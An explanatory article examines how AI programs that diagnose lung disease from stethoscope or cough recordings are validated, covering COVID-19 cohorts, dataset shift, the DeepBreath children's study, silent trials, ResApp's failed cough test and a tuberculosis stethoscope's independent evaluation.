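The largest cohort of this kind with available results comes from an intensive care unit in Thessaloniki, Greece, and consists entirely of patients whom the Geneva team would have excluded. *Back to the future* (Kaimakamis, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2024) included all 173 eligible adults who arrived between June 2020 and June 2021. All were on ventilators and had acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which inflamed lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen. Staff recorded lung sounds at six places on the chest for 15 seconds each, on arrival and again whenever a doctor noticed an important change. Only 81 of the 3,474 recordings failed. Of the 173 patients, 73 died in the unit.

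Two lung doctors labelled the recordings without knowing whose they were. They disagreed on a quarter of the recordings, and a third doctor settled those cases. On average, the doctors heard squawks (very short wheezes, usually as the patient breathes in) in 12% of the recordings from each patient who died and 6% of those from each survivor. A computer also measured features such as the entropy of the crackles, which is roughly how irregular they sound. Each patient's lowest entropy averaged 0.35 among those who died and 0.31 among survivors.

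Kaimakamis and colleagues found that a one-unit rise in this minimum entropy multiplied the odds of death by 40 (confidence interval 1.6 to 976), in an analysis that also included age, organ failure and oxygen levels. The figure is so large because one unit is far more than the difference between typical patients. It is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.4 for a rise of 0.1 (interval 1.05 to 2.0).

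Minimum crackle entropy is a modest predictor of death. If the measurements follow bell curves, it would have an AUC of about 0.59 on its own, compared with about 0.71 for age and about 0.72 for the unit's standard score for organ failure on arrival. It might still improve predictions based on those two measures, but the article gives no AUC for a model with or without it.

The signal itself is also doubtful. Kaimakamis and colleagues compared 26 measures of sound between survivors and non-survivors and found that four differed, when one or two would be expected to differ by chance at the usual 5% level. One of the four was absent breath sounds, which made up 15% of survivors' recordings and 6% of those from patients who died, although the article describes absent sounds as a sign of the most severe damage. The analysis of survival at 90 days contains an error. It gives an odds ratio of 0.939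 for mean crackle entropy, with an interval from about 45,000 to 2.1 billion, but an interval must contain its own estimate. The analysis also included both the mean and the median of the same feature, which are so similar that a statistical model can hardly separate their effects.

The timing of the recordings also makes it harder to predict deaths. Many sessions took place because a doctor had already seen a change, such as a new infection or failing organs, and the figures for each patient combine all their sessions. Squawks could therefore reflect a decline that had already begun. Using only the recordings made on arrival would test whether the sounds come before the decline. Kaimakamis and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and ask for larger studies, and they have published the recordings so that others can analyse them.

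Ventilated patients seem practical to record. An earlier study from the same hospital, *Detection of squawks in respiratory sounds of mechanically ventilated COVID-19 patients* (2021), used the same model of stethoscope as the Geneva team, the Littmann 3200, on 29 of them. But a ventilator controls the depth and timing of each breath, so a program that worked on ventilated patients might not work on someone breathing freely at a screening site.

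The Wuhan study by Zhang and colleagues included less severe cases and followed all 30 patients with daily auscultation until they went home or died. All six patients with Velcro-like crackles died, and the researchers concluded that these crackles predict a poor outcome. But all six were among the ten critically ill patients, nine of whom died. Even if the crackles were unrelated to survival, there was a 40% chance that the one survivor in this group would be among the four patients without them. The researchers also selected ten patients from each grade of severity, so the study cannot show how common the crackles or deaths were among hospital patients in general.

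There is also little evidence from other kinds of pneumonia, particularly for adults. *Longitudinal Multimodal Assessment in Severe Pneumonia* describes a study of children at four hospitals in which a program's sensitivity and specificity exceeded 92% when the same children were in the training and test data. For children who were not in the training data, the reported figures were only "above 50%" for diagnosis and "above 39%" for predicting the course of the illness.

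## Testing in other places and periods: dataset shift

Even a well-run cohort study in Geneva would show only how DeepBreath performs there, on people who came for a test during a few months of the pandemic. Another clinic has different patients and noisier or quieter rooms, and a year later the Geneva clinic will have changed too. These differences can make a program less accurate even if nobody has altered it.

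### What can change between clinics

The joint distribution of sounds and diagnoses gives the probability of every combination of recording and diagnosis. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines dataset shift as a difference between this distribution in the training data and in the test data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, split the distribution into parts that can change separately. They wrote about images, but the method also suits lung sounds. If Y is the swab result, Z the true state of the chest and X the recording, then

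P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z).

P(Y) is how common the infection is. P(Z | Y) describes the chests of infected and uninfected people, so it depends on what the disease does and who comes for a test. P(X | Z) describes how the stethoscope and the room turn chest sounds into a file.

The ages of the people tested can affect a program's specificity, because crackles become much more common as people get older. Suppose that a program has a specificity of 90% in younger people and 60% in older people. If a tenth of the 800 uninfected people at a test site are older, the program raises 104 false alarms. If half of them are older, it raises 200. The overall specificity falls from 87% to 75%, although the program is as accurate as before within each age group.

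The same chest sounds different when recorded with a different stethoscope. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, point out that predictions can get worse even when measurements improve. For example, a network trained on recordings from a stethoscope that misses faint crackles might raise too many alarms with one that picks them up. Adjusting the threshold for an alarm can partly correct this. Kevat, Kalirajah and Roseby (2020), in *Artificial intelligence accuracy in detecting pathological breath sounds in children*, tested a program on 192 recordings from two brands of stethoscope and reported its accuracy with optimised thresholds. A clinic that uses a fixed threshold might get worse results.

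The disease can also start to sound different, for example because of a new variant or because most patients are vaccinated. Suppose that 40% of infected people have affected lungs, and that a program flags 90% of them and 20% of everyone else. Its sensitivity is 48%. If vaccination reduced the share with affected lungs to 10%, the sensitivity would fall to 27%, barely above the 20% of uninfected people it flags by mistake.

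Finally, doctors in two places may define a diagnosis differently, so the same recording could get different labels. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this kind of change the most severe, because the relationship the program learned between recording and diagnosis no longer holds.

The table shows possible remedies, based mostly on the analysis by Castro and colleagues.

| What changes | Example | Possible remedy |
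|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Older patients | Give similar people more weight in training, if there are enough of them |
| How common the disease is | An epidemic ebbs | Adjust the predicted risks, if the new share of infected people is known |
| How staff record the sound | A new stethoscope | Convert recordings to a common format, or retrain |
| What the disease sounds like | A new variant, vaccination | None without strong assumptions; collect new recordings |
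| What counts as the disease | Different diagnostic rules | Relabel some or all of the data |

Whether a program still works for a new mix of patients depends partly on the kind of label it predicts. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the recording could change the label. It could change a doctor's label from "crackles" to "normal", but not a swab result. A program that predicts doctors' labels should still work at a clinic with more older patients, provided that the training data included enough of them, because the same sound still gets the same label. A program that predicts swab results may do worse, because crackles are weaker evidence of infection where many uninfected people have them.

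### When an epidemic ebbs

When fewer people are infected, a program can become much less useful even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table shows this for the imaginary test site of 1,000 people, where both are 80% and the share of infected people falls from 20% to 2%.

| | 20% infected | 2% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Uninfected people flagged | 160 | 196 |
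| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 7.5% |
| Share of all-clears that are correct | 94.1% | 99.5% |

If π is the share of people infected, the share of correct alarms is

(sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

If 11.4% of tests were positive, as in November 2020, only 34% of the program's alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct when 2% of people are infected, the program would need a specificity of 98.4%. The AUC would not show this problem because it does not depend on the proportion of people infected.

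If only the share of infected people has changed, the predicted risks are easy to correct. When that share falls from 20% to 2%, the odds of infection fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 49, so the program should multiply its predicted odds by 4/49. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 7.5%.

But it can be hard to tell whether anything else has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a change in image quality can affect a program's scores in much the same way as a change in prevalence can. In the example, the share of people flagged falls from 32% to 21.2% as the epidemic ebbs. It would fall to the same level if 20% of people were still infected but a new stethoscope had reduced the sensitivity to 50% and raised the specificity to 86%. Then 47% of the people flagged would be infected, but a clinic that assumed the epidemic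 had ebbed would tell them that their risk was 7.5%.

### Programs that changed with the times

The start of the pandemic provided a clear example of dataset shift. Many American hospitals use a program from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch the program off in April 2020 because of false alerts. COVID-19 had brought in many patients whose fever did not come from a bacterial infection.

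Other hospitals also had more alerts. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a study comparing the months before and after the pandemic began. According to the trade publication EHRIntelligence, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43% although there were 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were probably sicker on average because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so the increase does not prove that the program had become less accurate.

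The sepsis program's performance had probably been overestimated even before the pandemic. According to *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64.

Slower changes are harder to notice. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether patients will die in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study of operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk was 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk. For the same reason, the small fall in AUC among people who joined the UK voice study later does not show that the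 predicted risks in that study would have stayed accurate.

### DeepBreath in 572 children

Heitmann and colleagues, from the team behind the Geneva protocol, trained a children's version of DeepBreath on recordings from Geneva and Porto Alegre, in Brazil, and tested it on recordings from three other countries, Senegal, Cameroon and Morocco. All 572 children were under 16 and came to outpatient departments between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 407 had pneumonia, bronchiolitis (an infection of the smallest airways, mostly in babies) or a wheezing disorder (asthma or obstructive bronchitis). The other 165 were controls with no respiratory symptoms.

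| | Healthy lungs | Pneumonia | Wheezing disorder | Bronchiolitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 23 | 27 | 66 | 4 | 120 |
| Porto Alegre | 80 | 38 | 21 | 91 | 283 |
| Dakar | 17 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 31 |
| Rabat and Marrakesh | 32 | 0 | 19 | 8 | 59 |
| Yaoundé | 13 | 44 | 6 | 16 | 79 |

The total for Porto Alegre includes 53 children whose records did not distinguish between bronchiolitis and a wheezing disorder.

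Staff recorded each child at eight places on the chest. The researchers trained four models, each to distinguish one column of the table from the other three. In each model, a neural network scores every recording, and a logistic regression (a simple formula with one weight for each place on the chest) combines the eight scores into one result per child.

For the internal test, they used nested cross-validation.

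1. They divided the children from Geneva and Porto Alegre into five groups, or folds, with similar shares of each diagnosis.
2. They set one fold aside for testing.
3. They trained the network on three of the other folds and used the fourth, called the tuning fold, to choose the best version of it.
4. They fitted the logistic regression to the training and tuning folds, then measured performance on the test fold.
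5. They repeated this with each of the four remaining folds as the tuning fold, and with each of the five folds as the test fold, which gave 20 models.

The test fold plays no part in choosing the version, so its result is not inflated by trying many versions and reporting the best. For the external test, all 20 models scored each child in the African hospitals, and the researchers averaged the scores. Averaging usually improves predictions, so the table may slightly understate the loss of accuracy in the new hospitals. The baseline is a logistic regression that uses only the child's age and breathing rate.

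| AUC for each class against the rest | DeepBreath, internal | Baseline, internal | DeepBreath, external | Baseline, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lungs | 0.931 | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.703 |
| Pneumonia | 0.749 | 0.637 | 0.739 | 0.315 |
| Wheezing disorder | 0.912 | 0.889 | 0.743 | 0.614 |
| Bronchiolitis | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.870 | 0.896 |

DeepBreath kept most of its accuracy in the new hospitals, but its accuracy fell sharply for wheezing disorders. Such large drops are not unusual. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology programs in which 81% did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Disorders* reports that programs that diagnose voice box disorders sometimes lose 10 to 30 percentage points of accuracy on another database.

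One possible reason for the fall is that DeepBreath had partly learned to recognise the hospital. Of the 87 children with a wheezing disorder in the training data, 66 were from Geneva. If the 53 children without a clear diagnosis are left out, a program that recognised only Geneva would have an internal AUC of about 0.78 for wheezing disorders. Heitmann and colleagues had found that a network could learn to tell the hospitals apart, so they trained theirs on recordings from each hospital about equally often. This could not fully solve the problem, because only four children in Geneva had bronchiolitis, compared with 91 in Porto Alegre. To balance the two groups, recordings from each Geneva child would have to be used about 23 times as often as those from each Porto Alegre child.

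Background noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the baseline does not use sound and its AUC for wheezing disorders fell even further, from 0.889 to 0.614. The children in the African hospitals must have differed in age, breathing rate or how doctors diagnosed them, and some of these differences could also have affected DeepBreath.

The pneumonia result is hard to interpret because 44 of the 49 children with pneumonia in the external test were from Yaoundé, where only 35 other children were tested. A program that labelled every child from Yaoundé, and no one else, as having pneumonia would have an AUC of 0.80, higher than DeepBreath's. DeepBreath could not have learned this rule, because it was not trained on recordings from Yaoundé. But if some feature of the recordings there resembled pneumonia, DeepBreath's AUC would be too high, and if the feature resembled another class, the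 AUC would be too low. Comparing the 44 children with the other 35 in Yaoundé would avoid this problem. DeepBreath also detected only 47% of the external pneumonia cases, with a specificity of 84%, although a lower threshold would have detected more.

The baseline's external AUC of 0.315 for pneumonia is worse than guessing, so the relationship between pneumonia and these two measurements had reversed. DeepBreath's lead of 0.42 therefore makes it look better than it is. Reversing the baseline's ranking would raise its AUC to 0.685, with a 95% confidence interval that overlaps DeepBreath's. That comparison is unfair to DeepBreath because it uses the test results to correct the baseline, but it suggests that a simple model trained on local children might have performed almost as well.

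For bronchiolitis, the baseline did slightly better than DeepBreath in both tests, though the difference in the external test is well within the margin of error. This is probably because children with bronchiolitis were much younger than the others, so age alone was a strong clue. Heitmann and colleagues do not report a model that combines sound with age and breathing rate, so it is unclear how much DeepBreath would help a doctor who already knows both.

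The labels are another weakness, because a paediatrician made each diagnosis after listening to the child's chest. According to the paper, doctors used X-rays to confirm pneumonia only where possible and otherwise relied on crackles, or on fever with laboured breathing, although EPFL's article about the study describes the pneumonia as "radiographically confirmed". DeepBreath may therefore have learned partly to reproduce doctors' judgements of what they hear.

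Heitmann and colleagues also combined the four models into one that chooses among the four classes, which is what a doctor would need. Its performance dropped significantly in the new hospitals. They conclude that it needs more data before real-world use.

### What the attention maps can prove

To check that DeepBreath was using breathing rather than background noise, Heitmann and colleagues examined which parts of each recording it relied on. The network divides a recording into short overlapping segments. For each segment i it calculates a prediction pᵢ between 0 and 1, and a number vᵢ that determines how much the segment counts. It converts these numbers into attention values that add up to 1:

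gᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / [exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(v_T)],

where T is the number of segments. The score for the recording is the sum of gᵢ × pᵢ. If three segments have predictions of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and attention values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 0.60, whereas a plain average would be 0.40.

Plotting the attention values over time produces a map that researchers can compare with the child's breathing. Doctors had marked when each child in Geneva breathed in and out, so Heitmann and colleagues could calculate the mean attention during each phase and then the mean-attention difference,

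MAD = (attention when breathing out − attention when breathing in) / the larger of the two.

A positive value means that the network gave more weight to breathing out. The values were spread evenly around zero for healthy children but tended to be positive for most of the diseases, which makes sense because abnormal sounds are more common when breathing out.

This pattern is good evidence that the network responds to something that varies with breathing, since a steady hum would not produce it. EPFL's article presents the maps as proof that the algorithm is not "cheating" by using background noise, but they cannot prove that, for several reasons.

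Every part of a recording affects the network's score, including background noise in the pauses. The network's design keeps every vᵢ between −1 and 1, so one segment can have at most e², or about 7.4, times as much attention as another. The maps are also blurred because each segment draws on about 1.3 seconds of sound, which is as long as a whole breath for a baby who takes 45 breaths a minute.

The maps show which moments of a recording the network weighted most, but not which features of the sound it used. The stethoscope or the way it is held can change the sound of each breath, and a network that relied on those changes would also give more weight to breathing. The team measured the MAD only in Geneva, one of the hospitals that supplied the training data, so the results do not show what the network relied on in Africa.

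People can also easily find a medical explanation for any map after seeing it. One example map highlighted breathing in for a child with asthma, and another highlighted breathing out for a child with obstructive bronchitis. Heitmann and colleagues consider both medically plausible. A stronger test would be to predict the pattern in advance, or to swap the pauses between recordings from different hospitals and see whether the scores change.

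### How the study compares with the 2021 protocol

The children's study is stronger than the COVID-19 protocol in most respects, but not all.

| | COVID-19 protocol | Study of children |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One centre | Six hospitals in five countries |
| Test in new places | None | 169 children in four hospitals |
| Choice of the best version | No separate test promised | Separate tuning and test folds |
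| Simple model for comparison | None | Age and breathing rate |
| Uninfected people or controls | People at a test site, many with symptoms | Children without respiratory symptoms, as well as other diseases |
| Reference standard | Swab, independent of the sound | Doctor's diagnosis after listening |
| Stethoscope | Littmann 3200 | Littmann 3200 |

Both studies use a single model of stethoscope, so neither tests performance with a new device. All the hospitals in the children's study also followed the same recording protocol and recruited patients in the same period. The external test therefore covers new patients, rooms and staff, but not new equipment or a later year. According to EPFL, a major next task is to repeat the study with the Pneumoscope, the team's own device.

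External validation also differs from prospective validation, as *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* explains. Prospective validation means testing an already fixed model on patients recruited afterwards, possibly in the same hospital. The COVID-19 protocol provides neither kind of validation, because researchers collect the data prospectively but build the model from that same data.

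### Should every hospital run its own test?

Researchers agree that a good result in one hospital is not enough, but disagree about the next step. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, calls external validation "a primary safety requirement" and recommends testing at several institutions and reporting each one's results. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) also consider external validation essential, and want journals to make good validation practices a benchmark for publication.

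Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that this emphasis can lead researchers to reject useful programs. They imagine a hospital that builds a program to predict a contagious bowel infection and uses it successfully to prevent outbreaks. A second hospital adopts the program and gets poor results, because the first has a policy on antibiotic use and the second does not. They think the first hospital should clearly keep using the program. They add that a program designed to work everywhere often works only moderately well in any one place.

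Van Calster and colleagues object to calling a model "validated", because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. A test in one hospital shows only how well the model worked there at that time. Their best example is a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths that it predicted. In a new group, that number could be anywhere from 23 to 189, and the AUC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, so a team that tested the model in only one place could have found it either excellent or poor. Van Calster and colleagues therefore doubt that journals should require one external validation, because this might encourage researchers to report whichever hospital gave a good result.

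In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal, that each hospital test a program on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. At first the program would run in "silent mode", making predictions that doctors do not see. The hospital would compare the predictions with what happened, adjust the program to local patients, and keep checking it after doctors start to use it.

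Local data may be especially valuable. In intensive care, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models trained only on a hospital's own patients often did better than complex ones trained elsewhere.

However, a local test cannot show whether a program has learned a sign of disease or a local recording cue. If a hospital puts infected patients in a room with a noisy fan, a program that recognises the fan will pass every test there for as long as the fan stays noisy. A test at another hospital could expose the problem. Futoma and colleagues recognise this danger and ask whether a program is right "for the right reasons". They also accept that findings about the disease itself should not depend on local equipment. The Geneva team hoped to find acoustic signatures of COVID-19 itself, so its results would need to hold in other places.

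Many clinics also cannot run a useful local test. If 2% of visitors are infected, a clinic would have to record and swab 5,000 people to find 100 infections, the usual minimum for a validation study. A rural clinic, where a cheap AI stethoscope might be most useful, is unlikely to manage this. Youssef and colleagues argue that even small amounts of local data help, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. This is true, but at that infection rate a test on 100 visitors would include only about two infected people.

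The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Van Calster and colleagues want more external studies, and Futoma and colleagues write that data from several centres are the only way to know whether a model works at a new institution. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* offers a sensible compromise: the required tests depend on where people will use the program. If only one hospital will use it, testing it on that hospital's later patients may be enough to show that performance holds up, and a silent trial follows. A program for many hospitals also needs external validation. The Pneumoscope belongs in the second group because its developers want to use it in remote areas of several countries.

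### Checking a program that is already in use

Testing becomes harder once doctors act on a program's predictions. Suppose it correctly predicts that 100 patients will get worse, and early treatment prevents this in 40 of them. Only 60 then get worse, so the program appears to overestimate the risk. If the hospital responded by lowering the predicted risks, some future patients might miss treatment they need.

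Finlayson and colleagues argue that clinicians are important for noticing dataset shift. Clinicians should watch for predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and report changes in equipment, patients or routines that the technical staff may not know about. A hospital committee should make reporting easy, monitor the program's accuracy and switch it off if necessary. For an AI stethoscope, a nurse might report that the clinic has bought a different model of stethoscope or started to test people without symptoms.

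Clinicians are more likely to notice false alarms than missed cases. At Michigan the alerts were hard to overlook, but someone with an undetected infection goes home. People may also become less vigilant as they get used to a program. Finlayson and colleagues cite software for reading mammograms that made radiologists worse at detecting disease because they relied on it too much.

A clinic could look for missed infections by swabbing a random sample of the people the program clears. With 20% of visitors infected and a specificity of 80%, the clinic would find about 12 infections in 200 accurate swabs if the program's sensitivity were still 80%, and about 27 if it had fallen to 50%. With only 2% infected, it would find about one infection at 80% sensitivity and two or three at 50%, too few to tell reliably whether sensitivity had fallen.

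## Independent tests of a finished algorithm, and what regulators require

A finished program should be tested on new patients before anyone relies on it, because checks made after it is in use can come too late for the patients it has misjudged. Two sound-based programs, a cough test for COVID-19 and a stethoscope test for tuberculosis, have been tested this way, and both did worse than their developers first reported. The law often does not require such tests.

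### What makes a test confirmatory

A confirmatory test checks an existing claim, for example that a program detects at least 86% of infections. In an exploratory study, researchers are still looking for a program that works and can change it as they learn.

A result counts as confirmation only if the developers fixed the algorithm before the test, including its weights, its threshold and the way it prepares recordings. The patients must be new and come from the setting where people will use the program. The researchers must also write down in advance what result would count as success. People who had no part in the development should run the test, and the developers should hand over the program's scores before they learn who has the disease.

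A program can pass or fail a test by chance. Suppose the success criterion is a measured sensitivity of at least 86%, and the test includes 100 infected people. A program with a true sensitivity of 80% would still pass about 8% of such tests, and one with a true sensitivity of exactly 86% would fail about 40% of them. A stricter criterion requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 86%, which means the program would have to detect about 93 of the 100.

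A group of patients can also provide only one independent test of a program. If the program fails and its developers use the data to improve it, they need another group to test the new version.

Impressive results make it easy to overlook the requirement about the setting. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, it solved 83% of 304 very difficult published cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could look things up. On a set of emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The differences are large, although specialists or teams would normally handle the hardest cases. But somebody had prepared every case in advance and knew the answer.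 Real patients may leave out important symptoms, and many have nothing seriously wrong with them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital to see how the system performs in practice.

### Silent trials

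A silent trial tests a program on current patients without showing staff its predictions. Its mistakes therefore cannot harm anyone, and its predictions cannot change the outcomes researchers use to judge them. Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to run a silent trial before it uses a program.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program from a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original images, it had an AUC of 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, with 523 kidney examinations from 150 patients, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

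The new patients were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, so the team first gave the program each child's age and the side of the kidney. This raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the poor performance was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

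By then they had used the trial data to repair the program, so those patients could no longer provide an independent test. The team retrained the program on all the data and ran a second silent trial with 711 examinations, in which the AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version. The threshold was less stable. The researchers had set it for 90% sensitivity, but in the second trial sensitivity was at least 97% and specificity only a little over 50%, compared with 69% on the original images. A stethoscope program could fail in the same way if a new phone app compressed its recordings differently.

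*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that silent trials of hospital programs that predict which patients will deteriorate lasted between two weeks and ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. There are no formal guidelines for running silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 articles from 2015 to 2025 that described one. Most reported the AUC or similar measures, and far fewer checked the program's output against what clinicians on site established about the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that Melissa McCradden, who worked on both this review and the Toronto study, wants silent trials to become mandatory. Her group is preparing guidance.

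### ResApp's cough test

ResApp Health was an Australian company that made phone apps for diagnosing respiratory diseases. Its announcement *ResApp announces positive results for a new novel smartphone-based COVID-19 screening test* (22 March 2022) described a pilot study of 741 people in the United States and India, 446 of them infected. The program detected infection from people's coughs and reported symptoms with an AUC of 0.93. At one possible threshold, its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 80%. The company proposed using it before a swab test, so that most uninfected people would not need the swab.

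These figures came from cross-validation on the same 741 people. ResApp then recruited 1,566 more people in the same two countries for a validation study.

Unusually, a takeover price depended on this study's result. The drug company Pfizer had agreed to buy ResApp, and Biotech Daily's *Resapp Health* (2022) reported on 14 June that Pfizer would pay 20.7 Australian cents a share if the study confirmed the pilot and 14.6 cents if it did not, a difference of about A$50 million in total. For the higher price to apply, the program needed a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 71%.

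A week later, ResApp announced a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 58%. The table shows what these figures would mean for 1,000 people, 50 of whom (5%) are infected.

| | Pilot | Agreed minimum | Validation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 92%, 80% | 86%, 71% | 84%, 58% |
| Infected people flagged | 46 | 43 | 42 |
| Infected people missed | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Uninfected people flagged | 190 | 276 | 399 |
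| Share of alarms that are correct | 19.5% | 13.5% | 9.5% |

The program would have detected almost as many infections as the agreement required, but with far more false alarms. ResApp Health called this performance "not commercially viable" in its annual report, *Appendix 4E* (2022).

Choosing another threshold would probably not have helped ResApp. If the scores of infected and uninfected people follow bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 84% with a specificity of 58% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80, and raising the sensitivity to 86% would have lowered the specificity to about 55%.

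The validation study was not fully independent. ResApp ran it and calculated the results, which an outside statistician then analysed and verified, according to Biotech Daily's *Resapp Fails Confirmation Target* (2022). The lack of full independence matters less because the program failed, and the company had an interest in a better result.

Chance cannot explain the 22-percentage-point fall in specificity, which would be about four times its standard error even if only 100 of the new participants had been uninfected. Choosing the best threshold on the pilot data could have inflated the first figures, but probably by only a few points with 741 people. Most of the fall probably has another cause, which must be something that cross-validation could not reveal.

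ResApp's possible explanations were new variants, a change in the other illnesses among people who came for a test, and confounders or biases in the training data. The pilot offers some evidence on each. The program had performed consistently whether Delta or Omicron was dominant, which makes new variants a less likely explanation, although newer forms of Omicron had appeared by the summer.

The second explanation conflicts with one of the company's claims. ResApp had also tried the program on its pre-pandemic recordings of 1,007 patients with asthma, pneumonia and other respiratory illnesses. The specificity was above 90%, and the company concluded that the program recognised COVID-19 and not respiratory illness in general. If that were true, a rise in other illnesses should not have reduced the specificity to 58%.

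A recording cue would explain both results. If the program had partly learned how infected people's recordings were made in the pilot, it could have classified the old patients as uninfected because their recordings came from a different study. The program also did better on people with other illnesses than on the pilot's own uninfected participants, which is suspicious. However, ResApp reported similar accuracy in both countries, so the cue cannot simply have been the country. The published information is not enough to establish whether the program relied on such a cue.

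The company also did not report how well the symptoms predicted infection without the cough recordings. In the large UK study, a questionnaire alone did slightly better than sound, so much of the AUC of 0.80 might have come from the questionnaire answers.

Pfizer nevertheless raised its offer in August, and ResApp Health's *Scheme of Arrangement has been Implemented* (2022) confirms that Pfizer paid 20.8 cents a share, slightly more than the price set for a successful test. Pfizer was also buying the company's other products, including an app for sleep apnoea, so the higher price does not show that it considered the COVID-19 test a success.

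### The tuberculosis stethoscope

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. A laboratory can confirm it by finding the bacteria in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. The South African company AI Diagnostics makes a digital stethoscope meant to identify who needs this test.

In *The Development and Evaluation of AI-based Tuberculosis Screening with a Digital Stethoscope*, Rath, Coetzee and colleagues (2025) trained the program on recordings from 34 clinics in the Western Cape. Nurses recorded people with suspected tuberculosis, so cases and controls came from the same kind of patients, which avoids the worst problem of case-control studies. The researchers kept 1,169 of the 1,659 participants and set aside a fifth of those kept for testing. On the test group, the program had an AUC of 0.79, a sensitivity of 89.9% (95% confidence interval 82.4% to 94.4%) and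 a specificity of 50.4% (42.0% to 58.7%). The company paid for the study.

An academic consortium then tested the stethoscope in South Africa, Uganda, Vietnam and Peru. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercial AI digital stethoscope for diagnosis of TB* (Cox, Rani and colleagues, 2025) included 60 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 180 without it, all of whom had symptoms. The company received the recordings and returned a threshold of 0.608 and a score for each person, but never learned who had the disease. The sensitivity was 76.7% (65.1% to 85.2%), the specificity was 50.0% (43.0% to 56.9%) and the AUC was 0.66.

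The study had two stages. To continue to the second, the program had to correctly classify at least 22 of 30 people with tuberculosis and 47 of 90 without it. These minimums were low, though a program that flagged people at random would have met both less than 1% of the time. The program got 26 and 49 right, but the company updated it three times during the first stage.

Only the second stage tested a fixed algorithm, which flagged 20 of 30 people with tuberculosis (67%) and 49 of 90 people without it (54%). It would have failed both of the first stage's limits. With so few patients, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, so the second stage provides little evidence that the final version was better than guessing. People usually quote the combined figures, which look better because they include the first stage.

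Overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training patients, is only one possible reason for the fall from the South African results. The drop in sensitivity from 89.9% to 76.7% could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap slightly and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 30. The company had also trained the program on recordings from an earlier prototype of the device. The first study had about 30 recordings per person, whereas Cox and colleagues used six places on the chest to save time.

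The reference standard may also have made the second test harder. Rath and colleagues used a rapid molecular test, while Cox and colleagues also grew bacteria from several sputum samples, which can reveal infections with fewer bacteria. The program detected 26 of the 30 people whose bacteria were visible under a microscope, but only 20 of the 30 whose bacteria were not.

Cox and colleagues suggest that the program may need training or a different threshold in each country. Their results fit this idea.

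| | People with tuberculosis flagged | People without it cleared | Average of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19 of 26 | 50 of 90 | 64% |
| Uganda | 17 of 18 | 13 of 47 | 61% |
| Vietnam | 5 of 8 | 14 of 21 | 65% |
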